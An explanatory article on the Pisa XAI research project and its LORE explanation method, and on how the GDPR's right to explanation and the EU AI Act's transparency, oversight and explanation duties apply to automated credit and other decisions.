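# Fosca Giannotti's XAI project and explanation duties under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

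## The project and the explanations it produces

XAI ("Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making") was a research project that the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti led in Pisa, Italy, from 2019 to 2025. XAI also stands for explainable AI, the field of methods that make a machine-learning model's outputs understandable to people. Giannotti's team developed such methods for automated decisions about individuals, including loan decisions, and promised an accompanying legal framework that would meet the requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, the European Union's law on the use of personal data, has applied since May 2018. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

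*Justifying AI decision making*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, includes the text of Giannotti's grant proposal. The proposal begins with a story about a wealthy friend who asked his bank for a credit card for a vacation and was offered very little credit. The teller could not explain why. The friend kept asking, all the way up to the bank's executives, and learned that an algorithm had lowered his credit score. He got the reason only after a long investigation, which found that the former owner of his house had bad credit.

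A good explanation method might have found that reason in minutes. But the methods the team later built do not address the legal question of whether a bank may hold a stranger's debts against a customer.

### The grant

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of investigator-led research, funded the project through Advanced Grant 834756. *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*, a notice from KDD Lab, the Pisa research group behind the project, puts the grant at €2.5 million over five years, but the project ran for six. KDD Lab's *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making* gives 30 September 2019 as the start and 30 September 2024 as the planned end, while the last reporting period in CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making* closed on 30 September 2025. *XAI*, from ISTI-CNR, the information science institute of Italy's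 National Research Council, also lists a duration of 72 months. Giannotti worked at ISTI-CNR when she won the grant, and her closest collaborators were at the University of Pisa. By 2025 she had moved to the Scuola Normale Superiore, also in Pisa.

The project had five research activities. The team wrote algorithms that explain single decisions and combine those explanations to explain a whole model, and it developed models that are transparent from the start. It also developed languages for stating explanations as logic rules, set up a "watchdog" platform for sharing datasets and explanation algorithms, and collected case studies with users, including a study of trust with more than 200 health professionals. The fifth activity was a framework for studying how explainable AI relates to ethics and law.

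In the proposal, Giannotti tied this legal part to existing legal standards and to the GDPR's provisions on a "right of explanation". The AI Act did not exist yet, but in the last report on CORDIS, the team credits the project with helping to establish explainability requirements for AI systems under the Act.

### Black boxes and kinds of explanation

In this literature, a black box is a model whose reasons for an output are hidden or too complex for a person to follow. The second condition matters in legal disputes, because a neural network would still be a black box even if a bank published every number inside it. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) classified the ways of dealing with such models in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, and the project kept their basic division.

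Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged and reconstruct its reasons after training. Many of them train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box and that a person can read. The alternative is to build a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a linear formula. Post-hoc methods suit an organisation that already uses a model and does not want to replace it, but their reconstructions can be wrong. An explanation is faithful when it matches how the model actually reached its output, and researchers have to measure faithfulness separately for every post-hoc method. A model that is interpretable by design needs no reconstruction, though Guidotti and colleagues note that interpretability sometimes reduces accuracy.

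Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why this customer got this credit limit. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as how the bank's system sets limits. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from within the project, describes the trade-off between local and global surrogates. A single global surrogate takes little computation to run but often misses complex patterns in the black box. A local surrogate fits the area around one case more closely, but it takes more computation, depends on its settings and can be unstable or misleading.

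Giannotti planned to start with local explanations. The group's *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposed extracting many of them and merging them into a global one. By the end of the project, the team had also tried working from global to local. Its ILLUME method, the subject of the 2025 paper, trains a neural network that gives each case its own linear transformation of the input features. The method then fits one simple surrogate to all the transformed cases and derives the local explanations from that surrogate.

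### How LORE works

The team's main method is LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations). *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced it more than a year before the grant began, and the last project report still describes it as the core of the work. LORE is post-hoc and local, and it works on any black box because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

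LORE's designers assumed that people can understand elementary logic rules, although *The explanation dialogues*, a study with experts on what the GDPR requires, found that the explanations it presented were hard to understand. They also assumed that whoever runs LORE can query the black box as often as necessary. They argue that this is realistic in a court case or when a company tests its own product. An applicant rejected by a bank doesn't have that access, so in practice the bank, or somebody else with access to its model, has to produce the explanation.

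In the paper's notation, the black box is a function *b* that takes a case *x*, described by *m* features, and returns one of two decisions *y*. LORE builds a readable model *c* that imitates *b* near *x*, and reads from it an explanation

e = ⟨ r = (p → y), Φ ⟩

where *r* is a factual rule, saying that conditions *p* lead to decision *y*, and Φ is a set of counterfactual rules, each giving conditions that lead to the opposite decision.

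*Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, the journal version of the work by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, illustrates the steps with an invented loan application. The applicant is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car, and the black box has denied the loan.

**Generating neighbours.** LORE needs artificial applicants who resemble the real one, some of whom the black box would refuse and some of whom it would accept. It breeds them with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. The algorithm starts from identical copies of the applicant and changes them over ten generations. In crossover, two artificial applicants swap the values of two features, so a 25-year-old clerk with an income of 800 might become a 25-year-old employer with an income of 2,000. In mutation, the algorithm replaces values at random, following how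 common each value is in the data. The fittest candidates survive into the next round, and two formulas define fitness:

fitness₌(z) = I(b(z) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

fitness≠(z) = I(b(z) ≠ b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

Here *z* is a candidate, I(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and d(x, z) is the distance between the candidate and the applicant on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm runs once with each formula, which yields a balanced set of close neighbours, some with the same decision as the applicant and some with the other one.

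Suppose a candidate matches the applicant in everything except that he owns a car. The distance measure weights the categorical features (job and car) and the numerical ones (age and income) by how many there are of each. Here there are two of each, so both groups get a weight of ½. One of the two categorical features differs and the numerical ones are identical, so d = ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 0.25. If the black box refuses this candidate too, he scores 1 + 0.75 − 0 = 1.75 on the first formula and 0.75 on the second. If it accepts him, the scores swap. An exact copy of the applicant scores only 1 and 0 because the last term penalises copies, which pushes the search towards new cases.

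LORE runs the black box on every artificial application, about 1,000 of them in the experiments, then trains a decision tree on the applications and the resulting decisions. Like other local methods, it relies on the idea that the boundary between "grant" and "deny" may be very complicated across all possible applicants but is probably simple around any one of them.

**Reading off the rules.** The real applicant follows one path through the tree, and the conditions on that path form the factual rule:

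{age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900} → deny

For the counterfactual rules, LORE collects every path that ends in "grant" and counts how many conditions on each path the applicant fails. The example tree has four such paths.

| Path to "grant" | Conditions the applicant fails | Number |
|---|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, clerk, income > 900 | income | 1 |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, employer | job | 1 |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, owns a car | age, car | 2 |
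| age > 25, income > 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps the paths with the lowest count. The applicant learns that the model refused the loan because he is a clerk aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900, and that it would have granted it if his income were above 900 or if he were an employer. Because the output is a rule, he learns the income threshold, not just one example of an application that would have passed.

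The count does not reflect effort, so earning 101 more and becoming an employer each count as one change. The 2018 paper acknowledges in a footnote that a rule can also require impossible changes, such as a lower age or a different race. Later versions of LORE let the user exclude such changes.

Guidotti and colleagues give a similar example from real output, for one customer in a German credit dataset used to separate good creditors from bad. The factual rule has four conditions: a credit amount above 836, home ownership, no other debtors and a credit history marked "critical account". Either a credit amount of 836 or less or a history marked "all paid back" would be enough to reverse the classification. The customer could ask for a smaller loan but could not change their credit history.

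### What the output leaves out

LORE's rules come from the tree, so they describe the black box only as far as the tree imitates it well. Guidotti and colleagues tested this on three datasets and several kinds of black box. On average, the tree and the black box gave the same decision on 96% of the cases LORE had to explain, but on only 59% of the counterfactual cases, which were built to show what would change the outcome. The four other ways of generating neighbours in that test did worse on the counterfactual cases, scoring between 35% and 50%. Even with LORE, an applicant who raised his income past the threshold would have had a real chance of a second refusal. A later version checks each counterfactual case against the black box and withholds the ones that fail.

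The reasons can also change between runs, because the genetic search is partly random. The team ran LORE ten times on the same cases and compared which features the factual rules mentioned. They scored each pair of rules by dividing the number of features the two shared by the number that appeared in either, so identical sets would score 1. For neural networks on the German credit data, LORE averaged 0.69 and the rival method Anchor 0.53. A bank that ran LORE twice on one refusal could therefore get two partly different lists of reasons and have to decide which to send. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), a paper by outside researchers who used the team's published code, reports that LORE occasionally returned no rules at all, and that some rules described a person who belonged to two categories of the same feature at once, which is impossible.

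Better engineering can reduce these faults, but it would not make the output a justification, meaning an account of why a decision is lawful. One of the team's examples concerns COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk that a defendant in the United States will reoffend. Under the factual rule in that example, a defendant who is 39 or under, is African-American and has reoffended before is classed as high risk. One of the counterfactual rules changes only the defendant's race. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that a judge could use such an explanation to discover that the system is biased against black defendants. This would be useful, but the judge has to supply the rule against discrimination, because LORE would print a condition on race in the same format as a condition on income.

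A model can also discriminate when the rule explaining its decision doesn't mention race or sex. The team's 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues describes a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. The program had no information on ethnicity, but it used surnames and places of birth to mark down ethnic minorities and women. A LORE rule for one of those rejections could have mentioned place of birth but not ethnicity, and it would have been faithful to the program even though the decision was unfair.

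LORE's explanations can only refer to features that the black box receives. Suppose the bank in Giannotti's story fed its model a field for bad credit at the customer's address. LORE's rule could have included that field, and the friend would have had his answer. If the model instead received a single score from an outside credit agency, the rule would have cited only a score below some threshold, and the friend would not have learned about the former owner of the house.

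## The GDPR's right to explanation and the group's reading of it

The GDPR entitles people to some account of an automated decision about them, but the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble that sets out the law's aims, and not in any of the articles. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the main point in February 2025.

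### What the provisions require

The controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, owes these duties to the data subject, the person whose data it uses. Three articles require the same information at different moments. The controller must disclose any automated decision-making and, at least for decisions under Article 22, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences for the person.

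| Provision | When it applies | What the person is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets the data from somewhere else | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks for access | The same |
| Article 22(3) | The controller bases a solely automated decision on a contract or on consent | Human intervention, a chance to state a view, a chance to contest the decision |
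| Recital 71 | A solely automated decision significantly affects the person | All three safeguards, and "an explanation of the decision reached" |

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. For contracts and consent, the controller must provide at least the three safeguards in the table. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

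If a bank employee genuinely weighs each application, Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap.

### The academic dispute

Two years before the GDPR took effect, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that it would "effectively create" a right for users to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They expected this to be hard on industry, but also saw an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that avoid discrimination and make explanation possible.

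Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 article, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that the GDPR requires an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of why it reached a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 has the same wording, so they argued that it should have the same meaning. The European Parliament had wanted an explanation among the binding safeguards in an earlier draft, but the final text mentions it only in a recital. They concluded that the GDPR provides only a right to be informed about the system.

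Two other articles from 2017 found a stronger right by reading the provisions together. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that "meaningful" information has to help the person use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé derived a right to "legibility", under which people must be able to understand how an automated system uses their data.

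The recital alone could not have settled this, because the CJEU has long held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot override the articles. It can, however, help a court choose between possible meanings of an article. Supporters of the right therefore needed an article that could be read to include it. Article 15(1)(h) can be read that way, because "the logic involved" could refer to the system in general or to its use in one person's case.

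The argument from the right to contest also has a weakness, because a person can object to a decision without knowing the reasons for it, for example by asking for a human to review the case or by correcting a wrong date of birth. But an objection is much more likely to succeed if the person knows the reasons. Without knowing them, the man in Giannotti's story could have sent payslips to his bank for months and never addressed the former owner's debts.

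Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would do much good even if it existed. In the subtitle of their 2017 article, they called explanation "Probably Not the Remedy You Are Looking For", and in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) they suggested moving from a right to an explanation towards a "right to better decisions". An individual right leaves people to notice a decision, ask about it, understand the answer and find the time to fight it. Edwards and Veale wanted more attention to other forms of oversight, such as assessing a system's impact. The admissions program at St George's supports their concern, since a rejected applicant could hardly have discovered the pattern of discrimination from a single rejection. However, they were questioning how much the law should rely on the right, which is compatible with the right existing.

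Wachter and Mittelstadt, this time with Chris Russell, also proposed a solution that did not depend on the legal dispute. They repeated in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation, and added that explaining how a complex system reached a specific decision is technically difficult. They suggested giving people counterfactuals instead, which can help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time without an explanation of the system's internal logic.

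### The group's position

Giannotti and her colleagues assumed that the right existed and tried to make it workable. In their 2018 position paper, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, they wrote that the GDPR "introduces a right of explanation". They combined Article 15's phrase about meaningful information with the conditions of Article 22, cited the European Commission's data protection website and then turned directly to the technology. They warned that without technology to explain black boxes, the right would either remain a "dead letter" or outlaw many of them.

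The project's grant proposal also took the "right of explanation" as given. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues then published a version of the position paper at the 2019 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence as *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*. The word "meaningful" echoes the GDPR.

This was a reasonable starting point for computer scientists, who could not wait for the courts. But the team still had to decide what an explanation must contain, and its answer went well beyond the text of the GDPR. The team thought people should be able to reason about how a system uses their inputs, which features matter most, whether it relies on latent features (ones it derives from the data), why it reached a specific decision and how they could get a better decision in future. The GDPR's articles do not entitle anyone to advice on that last point. The team also wanted explanations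 to be "sound and complete in statistical and causal terms" while remaining comprehensible to users, developers, regulators and civil rights groups.

The position paper also distinguishes between developers and outsiders, which matters for the legal duty. A developer can produce an explanation along with the model and use it to check the model for errors and unfairness. An outsider has a harder task, because they usually lack the training data and sometimes don't know every feature the model uses. A controller can be in either position. For example, a phone company that turns customers away based on credit scores bought from an agency is an outsider to the scoring model.

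### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

The first of the two CJEU cases concerned this division of labour. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. According to *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a summary of the case, a consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the erasure of data. SCHUFA had only produced the score, and a lender had refused the credit. If the score was not itself a decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, while the lender probably could not explain how the score had been calculated.

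In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, as a result, the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". The case then went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which, according to the law firm Michalsons, had to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

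The ruling helps with outside credit scores. A bank that runs LORE on its own model cannot use it to find out how an outside score was calculated. If the bank relied heavily on that score, the agency that produced it must now explain it, and the agency has the data and the model. Scores can also vary widely between agencies. The position paper cites a US study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between credit bureaus.

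### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more.

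The agency lost in October 2019, when an Austrian federal court found that it had told CK too little for her to understand her score. It had said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The decision became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it, saying that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new. CK sued again before the Vienna administrative court. That court found clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, since it suggested that CK had very good credit, while the actual assessment had led to a refusal over a payment of €10 a month. The court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" requires.

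In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it reached. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The court compared language versions of the GDPR and found that the equivalents of "meaningful" emphasise usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian, and importance in Spanish and Polish. In German and English, the word can refer either to how intelligible or to how valuable the information is. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

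The Court's reasoning is closest to that of Selbst and Powles. The Court said the main purpose of the information is to let people state their view and contest the decision, and that these rights would not "satisfy in full their purpose" if people could not understand the reasons first. It used Recital 71 to support this reading of Article 15(1)(h), so it did not have to treat the recital as binding. It also said that Articles 13, 14 and 15 form a whole, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had used to support their narrower reading, but it came to the opposite conclusion. However, the ruling covers only Article 15(1)(h), which applies when a person asks for the information.

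The Vienna court's expert thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It drew on the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's former advisory body on data protection. Under these guidelines, controllers should find simple ways to describe the rationale or criteria behind a decision. A controller also cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complex. The team's 2018 warning was therefore justified: a company that cannot explain its model will have trouble using it lawfully for such decisions.

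Austrian law denied access, as a rule, if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. In Giannotti's story, the low score was due to somebody else's bad credit, so the bank might well have had to use this procedure.

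The procedure also offers a way to check whether an explanation is faithful. The expert had proposed giving CK a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what the agency told her. The Court left decisions about such data to the authority or court. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can demand all the information it needs from a controller. If that power includes querying the model, the authority would have the kind of access that LORE requires.

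### How a counterfactual rule compares

For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to explain "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual rule. In the invented loan application from the LORE papers, the applicant learns that the model would have accepted him if his income had been above 900. The rule shows which piece of personal data would have to change, how far, and what the new result would be, without revealing a formula.

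A controller may still need to do more than run LORE and send out the result. The Court said that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, so the Vienna court may also ask for more. The Court also required an account of the principles actually applied, but LORE's decision tree often disagreed with the model on counterfactual cases. The later version removes much of this problem by checking each case against the model, so the controller knows that the changed application would have succeeded.

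The person must also be able to understand which of their data the system used. A LORE rule contains only the conditions on one path through the decision tree, so the controller would have to list the other data separately. LORE was also designed to explain a choice between two decisions, whereas a credit agency produces a number. If the phone operator sets the minimum score, the agency needs to know that minimum before it can tell a customer what would have reversed the refusal.

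The choice of counterfactuals also depends on their purpose. Later versions of LORE can exclude changes that a person can't make, which is sensible when the aim is to help an applicant succeed next time. But the Court tied the right to contesting decisions, and the data that the expert listed in CK's case included date of birth, address and sex. If CK would have scored better as a man, knowing this wouldn't help her reapply, but it might be her best argument against the decision. A controller that filtered out such counterfactuals could hide that argument from her.

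### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. The three exceptions remain, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticises this as a departure from the current general ban. The proposal would not necessarily weaken the right to an explanation, because it leaves Article 15(1)(h) unchanged and more people could invoke it if controllers made more automated decisions.

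The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been less willing to change Article 22. By March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had found that the Council's first compromise appeared to have dropped the new structure. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to such decisions, but a recital appears to keep the Commission's point that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also make.

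A change to Article 12 could matter more for explanations, because people request them under Article 15. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A bank might have tried to use this against a customer who wanted an explanation in order to sue. The Council of the EU's May draft limits the new ground for refusal to cases where the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention.

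The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. The current Article 22 continues to apply until a new law takes effect.

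## What the AI Act requires and whether it requires explainable AI

The GDPR protects people whose data others use, while the AI Act works more like product safety law. It puts most of its duties on the provider, the body that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, the body that uses the system, has fewer duties. When a software company sells a credit-scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

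The three duties below apply only to high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and monitoring students during exams. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but it must document the assessment. It cannot do this for a system that profiles people, as credit scoring does.

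| Provision | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | Which high-risk systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use | Annex III and most of Annex I | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14 | Provider to the deployer's overseers | A system that people can effectively oversee | The same | The same |
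| Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |

### Article 13: from provider to deployer

The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. When appropriate, the instructions also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

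Two items required in the instructions come close to requiring explainable AI. Providers must describe the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", and they must give deployers the information they need to interpret that output. Both items are required only "where applicable", so the provider of a model with no explanation function could argue that it has no such capabilities to describe. The provider would still have to meet the general duty of transparency, which has no such qualification.

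The extent of the general duty depends on what counts as interpreting an output. A bank can use a credit score sensibly if it knows what the score measures, how often it is wrong and for which applicants it is least accurate. This is global information, which a provider can gather by testing a black box without knowing why any one applicant got a low score. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which analyses the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, likewise links the transparency requirements to global explanations, because providers meet them through technical documentation and user instructions.

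### Article 14: the people who oversee the system

Providers must also design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it runs
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
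- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system.

The requirement to interpret the output correctly is the best textual support for local explanations. An employee who is supposed to reverse mistaken refusals has to recognise them, and she cannot identify individual mistakes from an overall accuracy rate. In Giannotti's story, the bank's staff could have had excellent documentation and still not known about the former owner's debts.

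The Act does not require any particular tool. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The words "for example" make such tools one option among several, and "available" allows for models that no good tool can yet explain. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* predicts that providers will probably still need some form of local explanation to make oversight effective and to let people contest results.

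The Omnibus discussed below also narrows both articles for some Annex I products. The Commission can limit the articles where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well, and AI in machinery will instead follow requirements under the EU's machinery regulation.

### Article 86: from deployer to affected person

Of the three articles, only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected by the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on an Annex III system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

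The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure, such as systems that help run electricity grids. It also excludes Annex I products, so a patient does not have this right when a doctor relies on an AI medical device. EU or national law can create further exceptions, and the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

That last exclusion has become more important since the legislators wrote it. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no right to explanation. Shortly before the Act's adoption, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained such a right, although its author still expected the article to be useful. The CJEU has since confirmed that the GDPR does contain one. Article 86 therefore matters mainly for decisions in which a person takes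 a real part, since these fall outside GDPR Article 22.

Recital 171 could narrow even that role. It describes the right as covering decisions "based mainly upon" a system's output, according to the text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 86*. On that reading, Article 86 would add little, because since the SCHUFA ruling the GDPR would usually already cover a refusal based mainly on an outside credit score. But the recital cannot override the article itself, which says only "on the basis of". That wording could cover a decision by a bank employee who treats the score as one factor among several.

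Article 86 also requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure, which LORE does not provide. A LORE rule describes how the model reached its output, but the system's role depends on who at the bank saw the score, what else they considered and whether they were free to depart from it. The bank needs its own records to explain this. Explanation methods are more relevant to the "main elements" of the decision. If a low score decided the outcome, a meaningful explanation would need to tell the applicant why the score was low.

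### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is already law and is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. It postponed Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

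The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter, and it left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 in place. Article 86 therefore applies from that date. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also shows this. On paper, deployers began to owe explanations sixteen months before providers of the same systems have to supply the information behind them.

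Article 86 may not bind many deployers yet. It refers to high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those that legislators postponed. Article 111(2) also limits its reach. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would exempt deployers of every Annex III system in use today from Article 86 for now, because the postponed rules apply to those systems only from December 2027.

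A reasonable argument against this reading is that legislators named the sections they wanted to postpone, and Article 86 was not in them. The recital on the exemption also mostly concerns whether providers can keep selling existing models without new certification. Until a court settles the point, people refused credit would be safer relying on the GDPR wherever it covers their case.

Under the exemption, a credit-scoring model that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain in use for years without meeting Article 13 or 14, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

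### The Commission researchers' answer

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues concluded in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023) that the draft Act neither required XAI nor banned black boxes. They worked at the European Commission, which had drafted the Act, and presented the paper in June 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. Panigutti had earlier published with Giannotti's group, and CORDIS lists DoctorXAI, a medical explanation method she helped develop, among the XAI project's outputs.

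*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* describes a debate about high-risk systems. Some expected that providers would have to replace black boxes with transparent models, while others thought that providers could keep their black boxes and that XAI techniques might help them comply. Panigutti and colleagues found no legal requirement for either approach. In their view, the Act pursues its aims through transparency, which includes documentation, and human oversight, which includes interpretability.

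They also pointed out that XAI was still being intensively researched and had technical limitations, which is a good reason not to make it a general legal requirement. Two runs of LORE can produce partly different reasons for the same refusal, and a provider that had to attach an explanation to every output might attach an unfaithful one. The final wording of Articles 13 and 14 also supports their conclusion, because it describes what deployers and overseers must be able to do and lets the provider choose the means.

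Panigutti and colleagues illustrated their argument with AI-based exam proctoring, in which software monitors students during a test. *AI Cards* (2024), a later proposal for documenting AI systems and their risks, describes a proctoring tool called Proctify, which raises an alarm when it detects suspicious behaviour. Readers can use this example to follow the duties in order.

1. Before the university uses Proctify, the provider has to tell it what an alarm means, how accurate the alarms are and, when appropriate, how accuracy differs between groups of students (Article 13).
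2. During the exam, an instructor sees the alarm and decides what to do. The instructor has to be able to interpret it correctly and dismiss it, and must stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, which *AI Cards* also identifies (Article 14).
3. If the university cancels a student's result because of an alarm, the student can ask what part Proctify played and what the main elements of the decision were (Article 86).

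The safeguards in *AI Cards* include representative data, frequent accuracy tests, expert human proctors and clear protocols for responding to an alarm. All of these are compatible with a black box. If the university has a recording, the instructor does not need to know why the model raised the alarm to check whether the student was reading from a phone or looking out of the window. Credit scoring is harder to oversee in this way because a bank employee cannot check a default that has not happened yet. Proctoring is therefore a favourable example for the view that oversight can work without XAI.

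The third step had no basis in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Article 86 does not overturn the conclusion of Panigutti and colleagues, since it specifies no technique and leaves black boxes lawful. But it weakens the case for relying on documentation. Instructions for use can help a bank's staff, but an applicant cannot learn from them why the bank refused her. If a black box's output decided the case, the bank will usually need some kind of local explanation to describe the main elements of its decision. The lack of an XAI mandate in the Act should therefore not much reassure a bank choosing a model.

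### The Pisa group's reading

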